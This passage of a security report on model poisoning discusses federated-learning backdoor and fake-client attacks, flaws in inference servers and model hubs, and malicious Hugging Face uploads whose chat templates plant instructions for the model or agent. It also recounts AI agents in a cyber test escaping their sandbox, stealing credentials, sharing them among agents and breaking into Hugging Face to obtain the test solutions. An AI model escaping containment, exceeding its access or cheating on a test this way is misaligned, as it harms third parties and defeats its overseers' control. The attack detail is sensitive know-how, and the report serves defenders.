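Clipping also has to be in use. All 14 platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues offer federated averaging. Three also offer Krum, a robust rule, and two of those offer Bulyan as well, but both rules reduced accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test above. The survey classes six of the 14 platforms, including Flower, only as simulators. Of the eight meant for real deployments, two offer a robust rule. The survey may understate the protection available, though, because 12 of the 14 platforms list differential privacy, which normally involves clipping.

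Google clips the updates that phones send to train its keyboard, Gboard. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes live training on English-language phones with a clipping limit of 5, 6,500 phones per round and 3,000 rounds. The limit is meant to protect privacy, and in the algorithms that Xu and colleagues published, the phone's own code applies it before sending the update. Clipping therefore restrains a data poisoner, who leaves that code alone, but a model poisoner who controls the phone could skip it. For the two models that Google also trained with secure aggregation, the server could not check the length of individual updates because it could not see them. The evidence for norm clipping therefore applies to Gboard only if something forces a tampered phone to apply the limit.

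### Backdoors with uneven data and unreliable devices

Chen and colleagues examined backdoors instead, in March 2026. They simulated 100 clients, of whom the server selected ten at random in each round, and made between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious. The server used federated averaging without any defence. There were six datasets:

- images: CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST
- text: IMDB film reviews and AG News articles
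- tables: Purchase100 (the Purchase data again) and Texas100, which contains hospital records

Under the "practical" conditions, each client had a different mix of classes, slower devices did less training per round, and clients with poor connections were more likely to drop out before the server received their updates. Under ideal conditions, clients had equal devices, reliable connections and similar data, except in FEMNIST, which kept its natural division by writer.

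The six backdoor attacks were model replacement, Neurotoxin, EdgeCase, DBA, CerP and A3FL. EdgeCase is Wang and colleagues' attack on rare inputs. DBA splits the trigger into parts and has each malicious client plant one. CerP and A3FL were run only on images.

Researchers often report a backdoor's success rate in the final round, which can be misleading if the rate fluctuates. Chen and colleagues instead averaged it over the last tenth of training:

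average success = (1/m) · Σ aₜ, summed over the last m = T/10 rounds

Here T is the total number of rounds and aₜ is the attack success rate after round t. They also calculated the standard deviation over the same rounds. Suppose the backdoor works on 95% of triggered inputs in 25 of the last 50 rounds and on 15% in the other 25. The average is 55% and the standard deviation is 40 points, but reporting only the final round might give 95%. They also measured accuracy on ordinary inputs over the same rounds, to see whether an operator would notice the attack.

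Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Results under practical conditions |
|---|---|
| Texas100 | EdgeCase worked consistently, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of malicious clients |
| Purchase100 | DBA did well at one share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point; model replacement mostly failed |
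| IMDB and AG News | Several attacks still had high success rates, and the stronger ones did little damage to ordinary accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | Several attacks still had high success rates, though some fluctuated widely |

More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. On Purchase100, DBA's success rose and fell as their share increased. An operator would probably notice DBA there because the model became bad at its ordinary task. EdgeCase on Texas100 and the stronger attacks on text are more worrying because they succeeded with little visible damage.

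The experiment shows that uneven conditions make backdoors less reliable but don't eliminate them. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to random selection, but the experiment doesn't measure its effect. As they describe the set-up, the server selected malicious clients at random under both sets of conditions, so only the data, devices and connections differed.

Their attackers were also weaker in one way than those a real operator might face, and stronger in others. Their threat model rules out scaling up updates because they found that scaling can damage ordinary accuracy. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results may not show what an attacker who does scale could achieve. But a share of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning, and the attackers had no defence to overcome.

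The software that Chen and colleagues built can also run untargeted attacks such as Min-Max, but they omitted those results as incomplete. Their paper therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier findings about untargeted attacks.

### How often the server selects an attacker

Many experiments let the attacker take part in several consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues call this almost impossible when the server selects 10% of clients at random, because the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That is correct for one particular client, but an attacker who controls several clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round.

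With ten malicious clients among 100, and ten clients selected per round, the chance that the server selects at least one malicious client is

1 − C(90, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.67

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The chance that this happens in five given successive rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%, which is more than 13,000 times the published figure. The attacker also doesn't have to name the five rounds beforehand. A run of 500 rounds contains 496 overlapping sets of five, and the attacker would have a client in every round of about 67 of them.

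In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker who needs at least four malicious clients in a round must control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having enough selected. The exact number is 69 if the server cannot select the same client twice in a round. Either way, random selection is a serious obstacle to attacks that need several clients at once and a much smaller one to attacks that need a single client per round.

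Real systems don't select clients purely at random. Xu and colleagues explain that a phone can join Gboard's training only while charging and on an unmetered connection. It must then wait before taking part again. When Google set this wait to 24 hours for its model of Spanish in Spain, the shortest gap between a phone's appearances was 313 rounds. A phone could therefore take part at most about ten times in 3,000 rounds, whereas Neurotoxin's attacker took part in 40 to 250 consecutive rounds.

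An attacker with a group of phones could still take part in many rounds. About 4.2 million phones were available for the Spanish model, so 0.01% would be 421 phones. If selection were random, at least one of them would be in 48% of rounds. The attacker might raise that share by keeping its phones plugged in and on wi-fi all day. It might also alter the software to ignore the waiting time. Google's timer runs on the phone, and *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) also describes a scheme in which each client stores the time it last took part. Unless the server keeps its own record, an altered phone could report for training again before the wait is over.

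### Whether fake clients are cheap

The strongest reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues is that an attacker may not need to compromise any phones. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already pointed out that if every client has equal influence, an attacker with enough false identities can outweigh the honest clients.

Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are easy to create because one computer can run many simulated Android phones. The attacker fully controls these phones and has no antivirus software to evade. In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, adding 10 fake ones (1%) reduced a model trained by plain averaging to random guessing. When the server used the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset, 10% fake clients reduced accuracy by 32%, and 25% reduced it by 49%. The results barely changed when the server selected 1% of clients per round instead of all of them. On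 Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was at most 68% when the server combined clipping with the trimmed mean, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping.

These experiments show what fake clients could do once a server has accepted them. Cao and Gong assumed that a server would accept them, and did not try to register simulated phones with a live service. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that a server would keep them out, and suggested that an operator who can't block millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning.

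Houmansadr, who co-wrote that study, later took a middle position in *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024). The three researchers accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but think that applications built on third-party software may not be able to. They also propose a hybrid attack, where the attacker breaks into a few real devices, trains an image generator on the data found there, and uses the generated images to make fake clients' updates more effective.

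The comparison of the attacks used CIFAR-10, 1,000 original clients and a server that took the median. In each case below, the attacker controlled about 20% of the clients.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |

The hybrid attack did nearly as much damage as the one that cost 80 times more. However, Mozaffari and colleagues estimated these costs by assuming that access to a hacked device costs $1 and that one such device in 100 runs the target application. The cost also rises with the size of the system. An attacker would need about a million fake phones to make up 20% of the clients for Gboard's Spanish model. A government might be willing to spend a million dollars, but it would have difficulty hiding that many new clients. Small federations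 that let anyone register are therefore much more exposed.

Operators can make registration harder. Some systems limit how many new clients may join in each round, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). Android has also offered SafetyNet, a service that helps a server distinguish genuine, unmodified phones from simulated or altered ones, and Google's paper on its own system, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), cites it. The main dispute is over how many fake clients get past such checks, which none of the studies on either side measured.

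An operator could settle the question for its own service by letting researchers attack a test copy with all the usual checks switched on. The researchers would try to register simulated and altered phones, and record how many the server accepted, what each one cost, how long it lasted and how often it took part. They would also check whether the server accepts oversized updates. If fake clients stayed below 0.01% and the server enforced clipping, the optimistic conclusion about untargeted attacks would probably hold. If they reached 5%, the PoisonedFL results would be more relevant, because that attack still defeated most defences at that level.

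## Security flaws found in the software that delivers updates

An attacker who cannot get enough clients into a federated system may find it easier to exploit flaws in the software that delivers or loads a model. These flaws are well documented because researchers publish them, usually under a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

### Checksums in the Caffe Model Zoo

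*BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular sources of trained models. The Zoo listed 39 models, typically with a download link and a checksum for the weights, which were usually stored on another server. Caffe's download script correctly checked the file against its checksum, but people who downloaded it by hand could skip this step.

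The researchers found 22 entries with no checksum. The published checksum for Network in Network, an image classifier, did not match the file. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers concluded that users were unlikely to notice tampering even when it made a checksum invalid.

The mismatch was probably the publisher's mistake rather than tampering. The page's history showed that the publisher had changed the checksum once, and neither value matched the current file. A footnote in the paper suggests that the publisher later replaced the weights and forgot to update the checksum. Two years later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) cited the same mismatch as "indicating tampering", which the original evidence doesn't support.

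A matching checksum would not have proved that a model file was safe. Anyone who could edit the Zoo's wiki could change a model's link to point to their own page, which could offer a malicious file and its matching checksum. The checksum protected users only against someone who could change the file but not the page listing the checksum.

The researchers also tested what a malicious download could do. They put a backdoor in a detector of American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as a user might. With the trigger present, the retrained model was 62% accurate, compared with 70% for one built on a clean download. Multiplying the weights that fed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before the retraining reduced accuracy with the trigger to 45%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 75% to 68%.

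### Servers that accept new weights while running

Caffe's users typically downloaded a model once, but some current inference servers are built to receive new weights after every step of reinforcement learning. These servers generate the answers used in training, so if they kept their old weights, training would increasingly rely on answers from an outdated model. Restarting a server at every step would also update its weights, but would waste a lot of time.

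The documentation for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, describes three ways to replace the weights without a restart:

- from disk, where the server reads a checkpoint from a path given in the request
- from memory, where a training process on the same GPUs passes the numbers over directly
- over a network, where separate training machines send the numbers to the servers

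The server has a separate address, called an endpoint, for each kind of request. The documentation lists ten fields for a request to update weights from disk, including the path and an optional version label, but none for a checksum or signature. The caller chooses the label, so it helps with bookkeeping but doesn't establish where the weights came from. SGLang's separate engine for diffusion models, which mostly generate images, restores the old weights if part of an update fails to load. This protects against damaged updates but not against malicious ones that load without errors.

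Servers can also load adapters while running. SGLang can load and unload them on request. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes the same feature in the company's Dynamo software, which can fetch adapters from a local disk, cloud storage or Hugging Face. An operator can therefore offer many customised versions of a model without running a separate server for each.

These features are reasonable on a closed network where only the training program can reach the servers, but they become dangerous if the operator uses the same software to answer outside requests and leaves the update endpoints open.

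### Files that run code when loaded

To send or save weights, a program turns them into a sequence of bytes, which the receiving program turns back into objects in a step called deserialisation. Python's usual format for this, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading a pickle file from a stranger is therefore much like running a stranger's program. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, has traditionally used pickle to save checkpoints.

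SGLang's endpoint for updating weights from memory deserialised data from anyone who could reach it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) reports that an attacker could exploit this remotely without logging in, and that an exploit was already public. SGLang's developers did not respond to the initial report, but version 0.5.4 fixed the flaw.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how the security company Oligo found the same mistake in several other projects. Meta's Llama software deserialised pickle data from an open network connection. Meta fixed this in October 2024, but other projects contained nearly identical code, some of it copied from one project to another. By November 2025, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions. The vLLM project had left the flaw in its old engine but made a newer engine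 the default. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained unpatched. Not all of these connections carried weights, but an attacker who can run code on an inference server may be able to change the weights in its memory.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, avoids the risk that comes with pickle. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers in those blocks. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, so the file cannot call a function.

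But the safetensors format doesn't restrict how the stored numbers affect a model's behavior. The backdoored bus model, with v set to 1,000, can be saved as a valid safetensors file, and so can a language model edited with ROME.

Loaders for formats that store only data can also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes one in Ollama, a program for running models on users' own machines. Ollama did not check the sizes declared in a GGUF model file against the file's real length. A false size made it read past the end of the data, so an attacker could obtain passwords, keys and other users' conversations from memory. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, and version 0.17.1 fixed it.

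A model download usually includes more than weights. Many language models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Snyk's *sglang@0.5.11* lists a flaw that could let such a template run code in SGLang, and in May 2026 it listed no fixed version.

### Six flaws in SGLang

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six more flaws in SGLang, all reported by Apoorv Dayal. Most could be exploited without a password or key.

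| Part of SGLang | What went wrong | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter loading (CVE-2026-15969) | A filter for dangerous pickle content was incomplete | Run code on the server |
| Weight update from disk (CVE-2026-15976) | The server could fall back on unrestricted pickle loading | Run code on the server |
| "Dumper", an optional debugging tool (CVE-2026-15971) | Code could escape the restricted environment meant to contain it | Run code on the server |
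| Image links in chat requests (CVE-2026-15974) | The server did not check which addresses it was opening | Read local files and reach internal services |
| Server information page (CVE-2026-15977) | The page revealed keys if the operator had set only an administrator key | Obtain the server's keys |
| Weight transfer between machines (CVE-2026-15978) | Anyone could start a transfer if the operator had set no keys | Copy the whole model |

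The adapter flaw shows why a list of forbidden functions is a weak filter for pickle data. An attacker can get past it with any harmful function the developers left off the list. A list of permitted functions is safer, and a format that cannot call functions is safer still.

According to CERT/CC, attackers could use the flaws to run code, copy weights or overwrite files. It doesn't mention altering weights, but several of the flaws could allow that too. Attackers could run code on the server to change the weights in memory, or they could overwrite a checkpoint file. A stolen key might let them use an update endpoint as though they were the operator. Copying the model would let them test an edit before making it.

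Replacing pickle would not solve a more basic problem with the update-from-disk endpoint, which is designed to load whatever checkpoint the caller names. If the server accepts requests from anyone, an attacker can replace the model with a poisoned one in safetensors format without exploiting any error in the code. Only a check on who is calling, or on which weights they may load, can prevent this. The adapter endpoint gives an attacker somewhat less power, because an adapter normally affects only the requests that name it. To reach existing users, the attacker would have to replace an adapter those users already use.

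### What SGLang has fixed

CERT/CC found no patches when it published the six flaws, and its attempts to coordinate with SGLang's developers had failed. It had reported the same problem two weeks earlier in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). In that case, an optional backup feature for models spread over several machines accepted pickle data over the network without checking the sender. The developers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, a format that stores only data, but SGLang still used pickle by default. They had fixed some earlier flaws in version 0.5.10, according to a CERT/CC note by Cullen.

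INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), a later record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected by the update-from-disk flaw and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. This range suggests that version 0.5.16 was safe, but it may end at 0.5.15 only because that was the last version anyone had examined.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-15971*, which covers a flaw in the dumper, advises users to upgrade beyond 0.5.15 and says that a patch became available on 30 July. But OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), published in October, describes a way to run code through the same tool in every version from 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. Either the patch was incomplete or the tool had a second flaw. In both cases, an operator who had upgraded only to 0.5.16 and had the dumper switched on was still exposed.

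SGLang released version 1.0.0 on 4 December 2026. According to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, administrator endpoints now require an administrator key. This may be the most important change for model poisoning, because it restricts who can call an endpoint rather than what the data can contain. Its value depends on whether the weight-update endpoints count as administrator endpoints and whether the server still reveals its keys.

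The release omitted two security fixes that the developers had already added to the development version. One blocks image and video links to private network addresses, and the lack of this block appears to be the weakness behind the image-link flaw. The other makes the server for diffusion models check clients' keys. The new program that distributes requests among SGLang servers also lacks encryption and does not check clients' keys, so operators have to add both themselves. As of 5 December, upgrading to the latest release was therefore not enough to protect every SGLang deployment, and operators still needed to keep the servers off public networks, as CERT/CC had advised in July.

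### Stolen tokens and a hijackable converter

The model hub Hugging Face controls who may change a model partly through access tokens, strings of characters that let a program act for an account. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported that it had found 1,681 valid tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of these, 655 let their holder change files as well as read them, and 77 gave such access to organisations' accounts. Lasso could have modified the repositories of Meta's Llama 2 and of the open models Bloom and Pythia.

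Developers had accidentally published their Hugging Face tokens, which Hugging Face accepted as proof of identity. An attacker could have used one to upload poisoned weights to the real publisher's page without exploiting any flaw in the hub's software. Even a careful user would have looked for the genuine model there. Several large companies revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Revoking a token stops further use, but someone still has to check whether anybody had already used it to change a model.

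In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found a flaw in a Hugging Face service meant to make downloads safer. The service converted pickle checkpoints to safetensors, and an automated account then proposed the converted file to the model's owner. But the service had to load a checkpoint to convert it, which ran any code inside. HiddenLayer showed that a malicious checkpoint could take over the service and steal the automated account's token.

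With that token, an attacker could propose changes to other people's models under a name that owners trusted. The owner of a public model still had to accept the proposal, but a poisoned safetensors file would have looked like a security improvement, and a scan for malicious code would have found nothing wrong with it. A conversion service can avoid this by loading each submitted file in an isolated process without access to valuable tokens.

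### Abandoned account names

Programs usually identify a model on Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name, such as "citybuses/trip-time". In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that if a publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the publisher's name and create a model at the old address. Any program that still refers to that address will download the new publisher's file.

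Transferring a model to a new owner can create the same problem. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their developers may not notice the change. If someone later registers the abandoned account name and creates a model with the old name, the redirect stops and the programs download that person's model instead.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on models offered through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services. Its researchers registered abandoned names, got their own files deployed there, and ran code inside the machines that served the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names at risk. Google responded by scanning daily for models whose original publisher had disappeared. Developers can protect their programs by requesting an exact version of a model, identified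 by a checksum-like code, instead of whatever is currently at the address.

The demonstrations used malicious code because it gives immediate, visible proof that an attack worked. Attackers could have delivered poisoned weights the same way, even if pickle files had been banned.

### The gap between checking and loading

Some models on Hugging Face need custom code to run. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which developers use to run image-generation models, is supposed to refuse this code unless the user enables the trust_remote_code setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes how researchers at Zafran Security got around this safeguard. They published their findings in July 2026, shortly after attackers broke into Hugging Face's own systems by a different route.

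The library made two requests when it fetched a model. It checked the configuration file from the first but loaded the model only after the second, so anything that the loader treated as custom code but the check did not could run without permission. In one flaw, the library built a file name incorrectly, which made the loader run a file that the check did not cover. Other variants involved models loaded from a copy already on the user's disk, and in one of these the library skipped the check entirely.

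Another flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. If the repository's owner replaced a harmless configuration with a malicious one between the library's two requests, the library checked the harmless version and loaded the malicious one. Zafran measured the gap between requests at about 0.3 seconds, and it existed only when the user did not already have a copy of the model.

That may seem too short to be useful, but a popular repository gives an attacker many chances. Suppose users start 100,000 new downloads of a model each day, spread evenly. That is 1.16 per second, so on average 1.16 × 0.3 = 0.35 downloads are in the gap at any moment. The chance that a change of configuration catches at least one of them is

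1 − e^(−0.35) ≈ 0.30

An attacker who repeated the change would soon succeed, but each change would give the hub or a user a chance to notice.

Zafran reported the file-name and timing flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face fixed all the identified variants in diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May. The new version runs the check when the library loads the code, which removes the gap. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

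The fix restores the user's control over custom code, but the library still loads whatever weights the repository holds, regardless of the trust_remote_code setting.

### Models on phones and personal computers

If a phone app itself downloads a new model after installation, the signature on the original package doesn't cover that model, so the developer has to add a separate check.

The available measurements cover models stored inside apps more than updates sent to them. In *DeepPayload* (2021), Li, Hua and colleagues took the model file out of an app, attached a small network that recognises a trigger, and put the altered file back. They found 54 apps from Google Play that they could attack this way, including some used for security-critical tasks. An attacker would still need to persuade people to install the modified app or gain write access to their phones. The count therefore shows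 that many apps did not verify their own models, but it does not measure how many would accept a false update over the network.

On personal computers, attackers can also tamper with a model through the program that runs it. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that researchers at Striga had found two flaws in the Windows updater for Ollama. Together, the flaws allowed an attacker to run code that stayed on the computer after a restart. Striga had disclosed them on 27 January, and they were still unpatched when it published the details after 90 days. An attacker who controlled the updater could use malicious code to alter checkpoints already stored on the computer, without interfering with a model download.

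### Opportunity and actual tampering

A CVE record gives the affected versions and an estimate of severity, but not the number of servers on which an attacker could reach the flaw. A high score usually reflects the danger that an attacker could run code, whatever they then do with it. Even evidence of exploitation doesn't establish that anyone changed a model. In November 2026 an attacker used an SGLang flaw to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a cloud company. The company's incident report describes stolen account data and exposed requests, but no altered weights. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that the company had not given the flaw's CVE number or said whether SGLang had released a fix. Published flaws show that attackers have had opportunities to alter parameters, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone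 has done so.

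## Reported incidents, and whether any changed a model's parameters

Reports of attacks on AI models often don't distinguish between an attacker having access that would allow tampering, malicious code reaching a computer, and someone altering a model's parameters. Only the last is model poisoning. The table includes two cases described earlier, the PoisonGPT demonstration and the break-in at NEAR AI.

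| Incident | Access to a model | Malicious code | Parameters altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Researchers' own copy | None | Yes, as a demonstration |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Models in training | Yes, according to ByteDance | Alleged, not confirmed |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Attacker's own upload | Yes, a password stealer | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Some users' repositories, through exposed credentials | Yes, on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face found no evidence |
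| NEAR AI, November 2026 | An inference server | Yes | None reported |
| Five models found by malspark, November 2026 | Attackers' own uploads | Yes, in the files or by download | No sign of it |

### Interference with training at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a research team's model training. In a notice the following month, the company said the intern had written and tampered with code in June and July to attack the team's training jobs. According to ByteDance, this wasted computing resources but did not affect its commercial products or its large language models. It said online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated.

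Unconfirmed accounts on Chinese social media also alleged that the intern had changed the weights of colleagues' models by planting code in shared checkpoints, so that it ran when someone loaded one.

ByteDance's own account leaves unclear whether this was model poisoning, because the phrase "tampered with code" could mean code that stopped or slowed a training job, which would have wasted money without changing a parameter. It could also mean code that altered gradients before the training program applied them, which would be model poisoning because a gradient is an update.

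ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court in November 2024, asking for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). A judgment explaining what the code did would be better evidence than the company's statements or the rumours.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and ran them in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents using the models got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages.

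In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agents inferred the company might store the solutions to the test and broke in to get them. Hugging Face considers the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat on the test.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, on 10 July one of the agents found the Hugging Face credentials of 14 users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and passed the credentials to other agents through an improvised message board. The next day agents uploaded datasets built to exploit the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. The first dataset made a server return its own files, including passwords for the production systems, and a later one made a server run commands.

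Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these servers. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which triggered Hugging Face's automatic tests. Nobody merged the proposal, and the change never reached a release.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). It also reports that the company had verified its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) as clean.

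The finding on packages and images is the stronger of the two. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), these files matched their expected digests (a kind of checksum), so Hugging Face had positive evidence that they were the approved files. The strength of a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how thorough the search was, and the disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked the models. It might have compared the model files with earlier copies, or only looked through logs for suspicious changes.

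Hugging Face's detailed timeline, published on 27 July, makes the finding more convincing. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. They recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and matched them against the platform's records. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Hugging Face concluded that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

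An attacker's own logs are unusually good evidence, but the reconstruction covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after reproducing the encryption key.

Stolen user credentials make it harder to tell whether a model's parameters were changed. If an agent had used one to replace a model file, the platform would have recorded an ordinary update by the model's owner. Hugging Face advised users to review recent activity on their accounts, which is sensible because owners are best placed to recognise an update their team didn't make.

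A check can also miss a change that has already been reversed. If somebody altered a model for three hours and then restored it, comparing the current file with the approved one would find nothing wrong, but anyone who downloaded the model in those three hours would still have the altered version. The source-code repositories are a mild example of this. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches there, yet OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained after the clean-up.

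On 26 May, before the period that Hugging Face reconstructed, OpenAI agents doing unrelated research found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used them to create a new repository and run a small relay for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, and doesn't describe any change to an existing model.

Tampering with public models still seems unlikely, because it would not have helped the agents find the test solutions, and the recovered actions fit a search for data and credentials. But there is less outside confirmation than the number of reports might suggest. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident, and their findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue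 AI attack on Hugging Face*). They assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models, not the integrity of the files on Hugging Face.

The agents did poison one update channel, inside OpenAI. The package server there kept local copies of container images so that machines didn't have to fetch them from the internet each time. From 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw that made the server interpret the same request in two different ways. The server fetched an image from an account that the agents controlled, but saved the local copy under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it.

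OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had fetched the false image. The image contained software, so no model's parameters changed. A checkpoint server with the same flaw could have distributed poisoned weights under a trusted name.

### Malicious uploads

Most attackers on a model hub don't break into anything. They publish a model of their own and wait for people to download it.

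On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script called loader.py. On Windows computers, the script downloaded and ran a program that steals passwords and similar data. Hugging Face removed the repository.

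The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, which made the repository the top trending model on the site. The attacker probably inflated the figure to make the model look trustworthy. Downloading the repository did no harm unless the user ran the script. Researchers then found six more repositories with a similar script, all from one account and some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek.

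The attacker didn't need to change any weights in the fake Privacy Filter, because the script carried out the whole attack. The attacker didn't use an update channel either, but offered what looked like a new release instead of changing a model people already had.

A case from November came closer to model poisoning. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports on a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, done for a project called malspark. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and the models had a total of 2,428 downloads by the following day. All five were in GGUF, a format that people commonly use to run language models on their own computers.

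The account Mir2k published two of the models, which together had 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected companies to release. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an attacker control someone else's computer.) The account then uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file.

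A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where each block of weights starts and ends. The loader reads only those blocks, so it ignores anything after the last one. In the first model, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program to evade scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the second, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. This doesn't work with the safetensors format, because its loader rejects any file with surplus data.

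At first, nothing would have started the hidden program, because the models' chat templates were clean. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that inserted an instruction into every conversation for the model to begin each answer with a particular line of code. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, would extract the program from the model file and run it. The program could then steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

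Mir2k improved the attack the same day. The first new template looked for the model file in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the hidden program but not the instruction that would lead them to run it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining a program hidden this way with a template switched on later.

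The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who let an AI agent run commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This works much like a backdoor, but the attacker wrote it as a few lines of text in the template instead of changing the weights. The trigger is so common that most users would set it off by accident, which suits an attacker who wants many victims and doesn't mind being noticed eventually.

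All five models were still online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, though one copy was still available from Ollama's library. A Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026), says the last of them came down by 29 November, when the download count had reached 2,807. Removing a model from the hub doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

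Mir2k used a genuine update channel to turn apparently harmless models into harmful ones. The attack didn't require changing the models' weights, but they could still have been changed. One model's name includes "abliterated", which suggests that somebody had openly edited its weights, so a comparison with the original model would show differences whether or not Mir2k had also changed the weights.

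Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a tool that detects suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a file without them. Rebuilding doesn't change the weights, so any backdoor in them would remain.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

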